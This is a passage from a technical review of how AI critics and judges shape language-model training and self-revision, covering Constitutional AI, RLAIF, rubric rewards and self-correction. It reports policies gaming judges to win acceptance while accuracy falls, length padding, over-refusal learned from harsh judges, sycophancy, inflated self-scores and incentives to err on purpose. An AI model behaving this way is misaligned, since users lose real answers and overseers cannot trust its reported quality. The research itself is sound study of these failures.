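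Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and reached a broader version of this conclusion. They argue that the structure of an error determines whether training slows down, levels off or collapses, and that the error rate determines how much is lost within each outcome. This distinction resolves some apparent contradictions. Lv and colleagues found that a policy could learn with 40% of its rewards flipped, while another study reported that noisy data was destructive. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards at random, whereas the other study used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Those wrong answers lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics tests when they affected 10% of the data, and by 9.8 points when they affected all of it.

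That example also shows that the error rate still matters. The policy can't trigger a wrong answer key by changing its style, so there was no sudden collapse, but the harm grew steadily as errors became more frequent. Random errors can also cause a collapse if they are frequent enough to make Youden's index negative.

The survey's evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, then used it to sort the other results. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results came from one run or one pairing of policy and judge.

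Gupta and Joshi's definition of an exploitable false positive also risks being circular. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and researchers usually find that out by training the policy. Egashira and colleagues' two measurements can be used to predict this before training, since both need only samples from the starting policy and a trustworthy grader. But a developer can calculate them only for triggers someone has already thought to look for.

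## Reinforcement learning from AI preference judgments

Helpfulness and harmlessness cannot be marked right or wrong as sums and programs can, so developers often ask the critic which of two responses is better. Comparing responses cancels out any harshness the critic applies equally to both, but not harshness towards one kind of response, such as refusals or short answers. Training can magnify such a bias even when it is barely visible in the labels.

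### How a lean passes through the pipeline

People write the principles, and a model uses them to compare pairs of responses. A preference model learns to predict these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

An AI critic's bias can come from the principles it is given. A critic told only to choose the less harmful response favours refusals, because a refusal is rarely harmful. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that switching from strict to lenient wording strongly shifted safety judges' verdicts. Some verdicts also flipped when the wording changed but the meaning didn't.

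The critic adds its own biases to the comparisons. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve, including preferences for long answers, for confident answers over hedged ones, for agreement with the user, and for the response in a particular position. Developers can filter out position bias by having the critic judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. This doesn't remove the bias toward long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

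The preference model averages over many labels, which removes noise but not lean. Suppose the critic adds a bonus b to the true reward r of any response with some feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, where any general severity cancels, the log-odds that the critic prefers response 1 to response 2 are

(r₁ − r₂) + b(f₁ − f₂)

where f is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. The bonus cancels only if both responses have the feature or neither does.

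Reinforcement learning then magnifies any remaining bias. If the critic's bonus for a feature is b = 0.2, it picks the answer with that feature 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. An auditor would need about 400 such pairs to distinguish this from chance. But with an anchor penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the feature by e², or about 7.4, so a feature that starts in half of all answers ends up in 88% of them. This assumes that the preference model learns the bonus exactly and that training reaches its optimum.

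### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced this pipeline in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and a separate set of helpful answers.

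The critiques were sometimes reasonable but often "inaccurate or overstated". In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique calls it perfect. The third critique calls for stronger discouragement, and the fourth says that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned a child.

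These exaggerations seem to have mattered little. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and for large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. Each further revision raised the harmlessness score from a preference model trained on human labels, while the helpfulness score fell.

In the second stage, a feedback model received two responses and a randomly chosen principle, and picked response A or B. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to A and B as the label, so a label could be 0.7 rather than just 0 or 1. They trained the preference model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The AI's bias therefore entered only through the harmlessness labels, and the human labels probably limited how far the policy could go towards refusing everything.

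One aim was to eliminate *evasiveness*. Anthropic's earlier assistant often responded to sensitive questions with answers such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who labelled its training data had rewarded such answers. Their instructions had asked only for the more harmless response. The new model was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections instead.

The comparison between the two assistants doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback. For the tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The assistant trained on human feedback had learned from labels collected before they introduced this instruction, so the tests penalised it for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered its scores.

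The AI-trained models developed a different tendency. When Bai and colleagues trained them for too long, the models answered harmful prompts too harshly or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Like the planted phrases in the last section, such reassurance can be added to almost any answer to a harmful prompt.

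Bai and colleagues made three changes that seemed to help. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive responses, used all 16 principles when labelling so that no single wording dominated, and limited the confidence of the labels. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it almost always gave nearly all the probability to one response, so the labels were close to 0% or 100%. Clamping them between 20% and 80% improved results slightly, and clamping between 40% and 60% improved them further. Without the clamp, the policy learned more extreme responses.

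The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why. A label of 99% trains the preference model toward a score difference of log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, while a label of 60% trains it toward only 0.41. Clamping never changes which response is preferred, so it weakens both the critic's bias and the useful signal, much as a stronger anchor penalty would. Bai and colleagues judged these changes mainly by reading outputs, and they don't report how often harsh or reassuring answers occurred with and without the changes.

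### AI feedback against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Google, compared human and AI preference labels under equal conditions, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. It trained the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, with a preference model built either on human labels or on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. People then compared the two resulting policies with each other and with the starting policy.

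| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table was statistically significant. On a third task, people rated 88% of the AI-trained policy's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human feedback and 64% for the starting policy. This result doesn't rule out over-refusal, because the rating doesn't measure usefulness and a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%.

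Label quality had little effect on the trained policy. PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, and PaLM 2 XS on only 62.7%. Yet people preferred the policy trained on the smaller model's labels to the starting policy 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the larger model. Many of the smaller model's extra errors may have been random, in which case the preference model would have averaged them out.

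The researchers also tried direct scoring, in which PaLM 2 XS rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the policy trained with a preference model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a preference model learns from the starting policy's responses and becomes outdated as the policy changes. But with direct scoring, the critic also scores every new kind of response the policy learns to write, so any bias in those scores can affect the policy.

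In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues questioned how much the AI's judgments contribute. In many public projects, the policy first imitated answers from GPT-3.5, then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. They compared this with only imitating GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. Imitation alone matched or beat the two-stage pipeline for every base model they tried, and also when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 both wrote the first answers and gave the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing.

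The test should have favoured the preference stage, because the same model, with the same prompt, both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. Any preference the policy learned from the critic would have raised its score. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely wrote answers as good as GPT-4's, so the critic had few excellent answers to reward. Critics may still influence the policy, but the result shows that a gain after AI feedback may come from making up for a weak teacher, and that imitating a model's answers can raise the policy's score with that model as much as training on its preferences does.

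### Experiments that change the judge

AI feedback began with pairwise preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how it later expanded to rubric-based rewards, such as DeepSeek-V4's, for tasks without checkable answers. Rubrics make it easier to test a judge's influence because researchers can change the judge while keeping the criteria fixed.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring trained policies (0.043) was about as large as the lowest-scoring policy's gain over the untrained model (0.039). The table covers four of the judges on a smaller set of 1,000 prompts,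 with answers cut off at roughly 4,000 characters.

| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers at the length limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |

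Every judge made the policy's answers longer, but by very different amounts. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored below the untrained model, probably in part because the length limit cut off nearly all its answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty halved the average answer length without lowering the score, so the extra text had added nothing the test could detect. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, and the experiment didn't measure how strict each judge was.

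*QUBRIC* (2026) also varied the judge while keeping the rubrics fixed. The policies trained with its three judges were of comparable quality, but the Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, and more outputs from the policy trained with it reached the maximum length. Judges that reward different things can therefore produce policies of similar overall quality.

Some of the added length, and perhaps much of it, comes from the way the rewards add up rather than from the judge's taste. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. Because a longer plan is more likely to satisfy more items in the rubric, it strictly limits the length of the final plan but not of the reasoning before it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) changed the reward calculation to account for the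 difficulty of each criterion. Median length fell in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, by about 11% to 48% on average depending on the policy, and overall scores were similar to or better than those from ordinary rubric training.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing strictness when they compared judges that wrote a critique before each verdict with judges that gave the verdict first. The verdict-first judges were more permissive, approving more of the criteria that answers met and more of those that answers missed. Yet they produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Assessing all criteria in one call also made the smaller judge more permissive but, as described earlier, usually produced worse policies. Leniency alone therefore doesn't predict how good the policy will be. Both changes also affected the judges' accuracy and consistency, so neither isolates strictness.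 Zhang and colleagues used their conservative, neutral and permissive decision rules only to test verdicts, not to train policies.

### Direct scoring by a judge without the answer

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how a judge's errors change during training. Two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, attempted school mathematics problems. A frozen judge received each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability that the solution was right. The study covered 12 pairings of judge and policy. The table gives results for the 0.5B policy on 200 new problems after 150 steps.

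| Judge | Answers accepted, start to end | Answers correct, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but no pairing improved average accuracy by more than 4 points. Training on the true answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was what limited that policy's improvement. The 0.5B policy gained little even from true answers, so its failure to improve isn't evidence against the judges, but its large losses under the weaker judges are evidence against those judges.

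Wang's results also provide the direct measurement of drift that Gupta and Joshi had found missing. With a fixed cut-off, the 7B judge initially accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers, and later 47%. The other judges ended up accepting 76% to 99%. The policy raised these rates without an obvious trick such as a keyword. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

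*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar split on open-ended tasks. All policies eventually earned very high rewards from their small training judges. According to a stronger judge, policies trained by non-reasoning judges became very poor. Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined, but less and from a higher peak.

### Refusals, hedging and flattery

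If a judge is too harsh on every answer to one kind of question, the bias cancels out when the policy has to answer, but not when it can decline. Suppose an approved answer earns 1, a rejected answer −1 and a refusal 0. If the judge approves only 40% of correct answers about some subject, a policy that always answers correctly earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so it does better by refusing, even though it knows the answers. If a lenient judge approves 60% of wrong answers, a wrong guess earns 0.2 on average, so the policy does better by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know.

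*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports the effects of training with an overly harsh judge. The judge marked certain kinds of correct answer as wrong, and the policy learned to refuse questions that it could answer correctly. These systematic false negatives carried over to new questions, and using a jury of several judges did not remove them because the judges had the same bias. In the arithmetic experiments, a policy could avoid such errors by changing its format or language. Here it avoids them by refusing to answer, so the harm to the user persists.

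The opposite bias, towards answering, can undo principles that a model learned earlier. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on written constitutions, then gave them 60 steps of reinforcement learning that favoured answering over refusing, and tested them on harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Putting the constitution back into the model's instructions reduced harmful answers in all 12 training runs, but most of the reward's effect remained.

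Hedging has been studied less. The preference for confident answers listed by Zhou, Huang and colleagues would push a policy away from hedging, but their benchmark tests judges, not the policies trained with them. Rewards that discourage refusal may push a policy toward hedging. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge that checks whether the response to a harmless prompt directly refuses. A vague answer full of caveats could pass that check, although the paper's separate five-point severity scale counts hedging as a soft refusal. The other half of the reward, a helpfulness score, may limit such answers.

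A reward model can favor sycophancy even when it is trained on judgments made under principles that discourage it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the model Gemma compare responses under Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, and fitted a reward model to its choices. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each preferred the correct answer when the user offered no opinion. All five showed significant sycophancy once the user suggested an answer, so a failure to recognize the correct answer can't explain the result. Neither result measures how much flattery a policy learns from these rewards.

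No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy under strict, neutral and lenient versions of one constitution or rubric and then measured refusals, hedging, flattery and length. Existing studies change the judge, the order of its output or the whole reward, which usually also changes the accuracy of the feedback.

### A cleaner signal or one shared lean

The Google experiments show that AI labels can be as useful as human ones for improving overall quality. The evidence that AI labels are also less noisy is weaker. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78% of summary comparisons, slightly above the 73% to 77% rate at which people agree with one another, but the AI figure comes only from pairs on which the human labellers were confident. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that, for both humans and AI, ratings of two responses contradicted a direct ranking of them in 60% of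 comparisons.

The main worry about AI labels is that a single critic applies the same bias to every example. If half of the human labellers favour long answers and the other half favour short ones equally strongly, their preferences cancel in the preference model. A single AI critic that favours long answers shows that bias in all its labels, and collecting more of them only makes the preference model more certain that longer is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* warns that policies may amplify biases they inherit from AI labels.

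Human biases don't always cancel out either. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers because they had all been given the same instruction. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that human annotators systematically reward flattery and that preference datasets over-represent long answers among the winners. Replacing people with a model therefore swaps one set of shared biases for another, some of which the model may have learned from people.

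AI labels are much easier to replace than human ones. The Google team estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much, so a developer who finds a bias can rewrite the principles and relabel the whole dataset. The new labels need checking too, because the Gemma result shows that a critic can keep favouring what it was instructed to avoid.

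## Written critique in repeated self-revision

Self-refinement changes the draft but not the model's weights, so the critic's bias can't carry over to the next task. Within a task, the critic influences which drafts the model rewrites, what it tries to fix and when it stops. A harsh critic can make the model rewrite good drafts needlessly, while a lenient one lets bad drafts through. Which error does more damage depends largely on whether the loop ends at the first approval.

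### A revision loop in four numbers

Suppose that each draft is either right or wrong. Four rates then describe the loop: how often the critic rejects a right draft, how often it rejects a wrong one, how often a revision fixes a wrong draft, and how often it makes a right one wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four rates to decide when to stop revising.

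In the illustrative example below, half of the first drafts are right. A revision corrects a wrong draft with probability 0.4 and makes a right one wrong with probability 0.2.

| | Lenient critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts rejected | 5% | 50% |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 30% | 90% |
| Accuracy if the first approval ends the loop | 57% | 85% |
| Average number of revisions before approval | 0.2 | 2.2 |
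| Long-run accuracy if the loop never stops | 92% | 78% |

To find the accuracy with stopping, let R be the chance of ending with a right answer when the current draft is right, and W the same chance when it is wrong. The lenient critic approves a right draft with probability 0.95. If it rejects the draft, the revision keeps it right with probability 0.8 or breaks it with probability 0.2, and the loop continues from there. A wrong draft can end up right only if the critic rejects it. Therefore

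R = 0.95 + 0.05 × (0.8R + 0.2W)

W = 0.30 × (0.4R + 0.6W)

The solution is R = 0.99 and W = 0.15, which average to 57%. The same reasoning for the harsh critic gives R = 0.96 and W = 0.75, an average of 85%.

If the loop never stops, the critic gives a fresh verdict in every round, and the model revises whatever the critic rejects. Accuracy settles where revisions break as many right drafts as they repair wrong ones. With s as the share of right drafts, this means

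s × (share of right drafts rejected) × 0.2 = (1 − s) × (share of wrong drafts rejected) × 0.4

For the lenient critic, 0.01s = 0.12(1 − s), so s is 92%. For the harsh critic, 0.10s = 0.36(1 − s), so s is 78%.

The ranking reverses because the stopping rule changes which mistakes are permanent. When approval ends the loop, a wrong draft that passes stays wrong. The lenient critic passes 70% of wrong drafts on first review, compared with 10% for the harsh critic. When the harsh critic needlessly rejects a correct draft, the model often keeps it correct or repairs it later. If the loop continues after approval, approving a wrong draft only delays its repair. But every needless rejection risks breaking a correct draft, and the harsh critic makes ten times as many needless rejections as the lenient one.

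The harsh critic in this example is also the better judge, with a Youden's index of 0.40 against 0.25, but that doesn't explain the reversal. The same reversal occurs with the two invented critics introduced earlier, which both have an index of 0.45. In the same loop, the lenient one gives 64% with stopping and 95% without stopping, while the harsh one gives 86% with stopping and 80% without stopping.

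The long-run values also take time to reach. If the loops run without stopping, the lenient critic's loop doesn't overtake the harsh critic's until the eighth round. A real critic may also give an unchanged draft the same verdict every time. In that case, a wrong draft it has approved stays wrong however long the loop runs, and the lenient critic's loop never gets near 92%.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the version without stopping on eight models and eight datasets. The researchers combined the four numbers into two: the chance that a right answer stays right and the chance that a wrong one becomes right. A curve calculated from a single round closely matched the accuracy over five rounds, and accuracy converged to the same value whatever the starting accuracy. Their prompts only asked the question again, so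 the match supports the arithmetic but isn't evidence about written criticism.

A strict critic's results also depend on the model's ability to repair its drafts. In the example, lowering the repair probability from 0.4 to 0.05 cuts the harsh critic's result from 85% to 58%. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a checker that is reliable on single answers can accumulate false approvals when a loop uses it repeatedly. If a model can't solve a problem at all, a critic that passes 10% of wrong drafts has a 65% chance of approving one within ten attempts.

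### When a revision is worth the risk

If the model revises every draft regardless of the verdict, accuracy approaches repair/(repair + break), which is 67% in the example. Wu and colleagues base a stopping rule on this value, since one more revision helps on average only if the current draft's chance of being right is below this value. Their method estimates that chance from repeated verdicts and error rates measured beforehand.

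In a stress test on school mathematics, the rule produced 60.6 percentage points more valid final answers than five compulsory rounds of revision, while using only 0.72 rounds on average. This large gain reflects the harm done by the compulsory rounds as much as the merit of the rule. In some of the loops that Wu and colleagues measured, revision turned nearly 94% of right answers into wrong ones, so keeping the first draft would have avoided most of the damage.

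The same trade-off applies to critics that interrupt an agent mid-task. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict when an agent would fail. It ranked failures above successes 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%, while GLM-4.7's fell by 0 to 4 percentage points.

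Adjusting the critic's strictness didn't solve the problem. With a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, Vasudev and colleagues raised the predicted chance of failure needed to trigger an intervention from 40% to 90%. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, always below the 57% that the agent achieved alone. Even intervening only in runs that would otherwise have failed would have added just 4 to 8 points across the three agents. On a household simulation, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and in a pilot, interventions rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones. At those rates, interventions help overall only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time. Qwen-3-8B's failure rate was above that threshold, and the critic raised success by 2.8 points in the full test.

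### Self-scores that rise without better drafts

Wu and colleagues also warn that approvals can rise while drafts get worse. If the critic approves correct drafts more often than wrong ones, this can happen only if its error rates change as the drafts change. With constant error rates, the approval rate would rise and fall with accuracy. *Pride and Prejudice*, an early attempt to measure this effect, found such a change in models that score their own revisions.

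Xu and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The researchers measured the errors in the self-scores with two statistics. *Bias* is the average of the self-score minus the true score. *Distance skewness* measures how lopsided these errors are:

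dSkew = 1 − Σ|x_i − x_j| / Σ|x_i + x_j|

Each x is the error on one answer, and the sums run over all pairs of answers. The skewness is 0 if errors of +5 and −5 are equally common, and 1 if every error is +5. The second statistic is useful because the average error can be zero when a few large underestimates cancel many small overestimates.

The translation task used 100 sentences from each of four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 1 point deducted for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The true scores came from an automatic metric that compared each translation with a reference. Bias grew in all six models because their scores for their own translations rose while quality stayed flat. A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba translations from the start and end of the loop for three models and found no measurable improvement.

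| Model | Bias, first draft | Bias, after ten rounds | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

In one example, the source text describes mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, and both GPT-4 and the human gave it −11. After two revisions, "he added" had become "he elaborated", but the meaning was still reversed. The human still gave it −11, while GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

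The constrained writing task asked for a text that used about 30 given concepts, and a program checked whether any were missing. Revision raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's texts that covered every concept from about 2% in the first draft to about 20% by the fifth round. But the model's own estimate of this rate rose much faster than the real rate, which then levelled off. Bias and skewness also grew on 100 competition mathematics problems.

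Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased critic. Each self-score contains random error, and a loop that keeps only higher-scoring rewrites favours those whose scores are too high by chance. Xu and colleagues also found signs of a preference for familiar style. When models paraphrased another system's translations, they overrated the paraphrases more than the originals, mainly because paraphrasing lowered the quality but the models rated the result as better. Repeated revision made texts more fluent and easier to understand, so the higher self-scores may partly reflect real gains in style.

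The study tested two remedies. In the first, a separate model compared each translation with a reference and identified the location, type and severity of the errors, but did not suggest how to fix them. With this feedback, bias was much lower and quality improved over five rounds. GPT-4 also corrected the sentence about the mice. The models could therefore make corrections that their own criticism had not prompted. However, reference translations are rarely available in practice. The second remedy was to use a larger model. The bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

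Newer models still tend to accept their own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh conversation, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each writer's errors were. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated or matched the original error.

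In five-round loops, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and approved. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. These loops behave like the critic that repeats its verdicts, where extra rounds don't help. Medical images are an unfavourable case, though, because the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on them than on general images. Neither study tests the strongest current models.

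A revision loop can also converge while errors remain in the text. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that successive rewrites change a text less and less until only small edits to wording and punctuation remain. It proposes stopping when the changes become small. This saves computation, but the loop would also stop on a mistranslation that the critic keeps approving.

### Harsh wording and needless complaints

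Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, varied the critic's manner. In their system, SCALAR, one model attempted a graduate-level physics problem, a second criticised the attempt, and a third graded it. The critic's instructions were lenient, pedagogical, strict, adversarial or neutral. The study used three problems and 900 runs for each of the three models that wrote solutions.

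Revision helped all three models in the study. With DeepSeek-R1 70B, for example, the average score rose from 67.3 to 80.7 out of 100. The critic's style made no statistically detectable difference for that model or for a smaller DeepSeek model, but it did affect the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose critic was the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku scored higher with lenient, pedagogical or neutral feedback than with strict or adversarial feedback, though the share of runs that reached an acceptable solution did not differ reliably between styles.

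This result is consistent with the harsh critic's success in the worked example. The SCALAR critic saw the reference solution, so it had less reason to mistake right work for wrong. The separate grader decided when a solution was good enough to stop, so a strict critic couldn't prevent the early approvals that make leniency harmful. The experiment mainly tests tone, and it suggests that developers gain little by making a well-informed critic sound severe.

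Deciding which criticism to deliver matters more when the critic doesn't have the answer. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a critic for coding agents that raises one issue at a time and follows it until the agent resolves it. Before the agent sees a criticism, a separate call to the critic model audits whether the evidence supports it and whether the correction is necessary. Another audit checks the evidence before the issue is closed.

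With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, the full system solved 73.8% of tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 65.9% without a critic. Removing both audits cut this gain from 7.9 points to 2.6. On DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, the gain fell from 8.9 points to 4.5. On a third test, removing the audits reduced the gain by 1 point, less than the variation between runs.

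Models that criticised themselves needed more filtering. Only about a third of their proposed criticisms reached the agent, and simple rules blocked nearly half before the audit. The most common reason was that the critic raised a new issue instead of following up the one already open. A blocked criticism may have been valid, so these figures don't measure how often the criticisms were false. But they show that a model can score its own work leniently and still keep producing criticisms when asked to find problems.

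Filtered self-criticism still improved Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each on DeepSWE. Unnecessary criticism hurt stronger agents more. With criticism, they solved more tasks they had never solved alone, but failed more of the tasks they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger models act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right.

### Correction without outside feedback

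The main objection to self-criticism is that a model that can't find the right answer may not recognise a wrong one either. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Some earlier successes had depended on giving the model information from the answer key, such as which of its answers were wrong.

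*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five newer models and no outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the models look for values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. The table also covers the multiple-choice parts of BBEH, a difficult reasoning test, and of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The repair and break rates come from the published counts.

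| Task and model | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 75.6% to 93.6% |
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 60.7% to 82.9% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | 35.0% to 34.5% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 27% | 23% | 42.0% to 47.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 77% | 11.0% to 13.5% |
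| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19% | 52% | 16.5% to 23.5% |

On SAT, the models could check each answer against the formula, and they rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, they changed most of their correct answers to wrong ones, yet accuracy rose because so few answers were correct to begin with. Choosing again at random would also fix some wrong multiple-choice answers, so those gains are weak evidence that the models detected their errors. Across the BBEH subtasks, revision helped more where two other language models rated answers as easier to check.

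The 2023 objection therefore still applies where checking is as hard as solving, but no longer in general. Stronger models may also gain less from a separate revision because they already check their work while reasoning. On the open-ended part of BBEH, for example, Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 80.9% to 82.3%. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that revision kept fixing wrong answers over several rounds while breaking few correct ones, and that an explicit critique step usually helped. With that step, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 55.6% to 58.0%.

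Training can change the repair and break rates. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. DeepSeekMath-V2, which a later section covers, refines its own proofs. But a model can learn to change its answers more often without learning when it should.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, tested how two Qwen3.5 models revised their answers to multiple-choice science questions after feedback. The feedback challenged the answer, supported it or asked the model to check it, without giving any information about the correct answer. When the researchers fine-tuned models on example answers, corrections and yielding to wrong criticism tended to rise together. The same happened when they rewarded the 9B model only for a correct final answer. It corrected an error on 3.9% of questions, up from 2.8%,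 and gave up a right answer on 3.7%, up from 2.7%.

ReCrit instead bases the reward on how the second answer compares with the first. Correcting a wrong answer scores 1, keeping a right one 0.6, staying wrong −0.1, and abandoning a right answer −1. With these weights, the 9B model corrected an error on 7.3% of questions and abandoned a right answer on 2.2%, which was less often than before training. The full system, which adds further weighting and a separate model that settles the final answer, corrected an error on 13.5% of questions and abandoned a right answer on 4.6%. That amounts to correcting about 25% of wrong first answers and abandoning about 10% of right ones, compared with 5% and 6% for the untrained model.

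At these rates, the break-even accuracy is about 72%, up from 46%. The untrained model was right about 45% of the time, which explains why revision gained it almost nothing. The reward is higher for fixing a mistake than for being right from the start, which could encourage a model to make mistakes on purpose. Training focuses mainly on the second answer, which limits this incentive, and the 9B model's first answers didn't get worse. *ReCrit* tests only one round of feedback, so the gains might not last through a longer loop.

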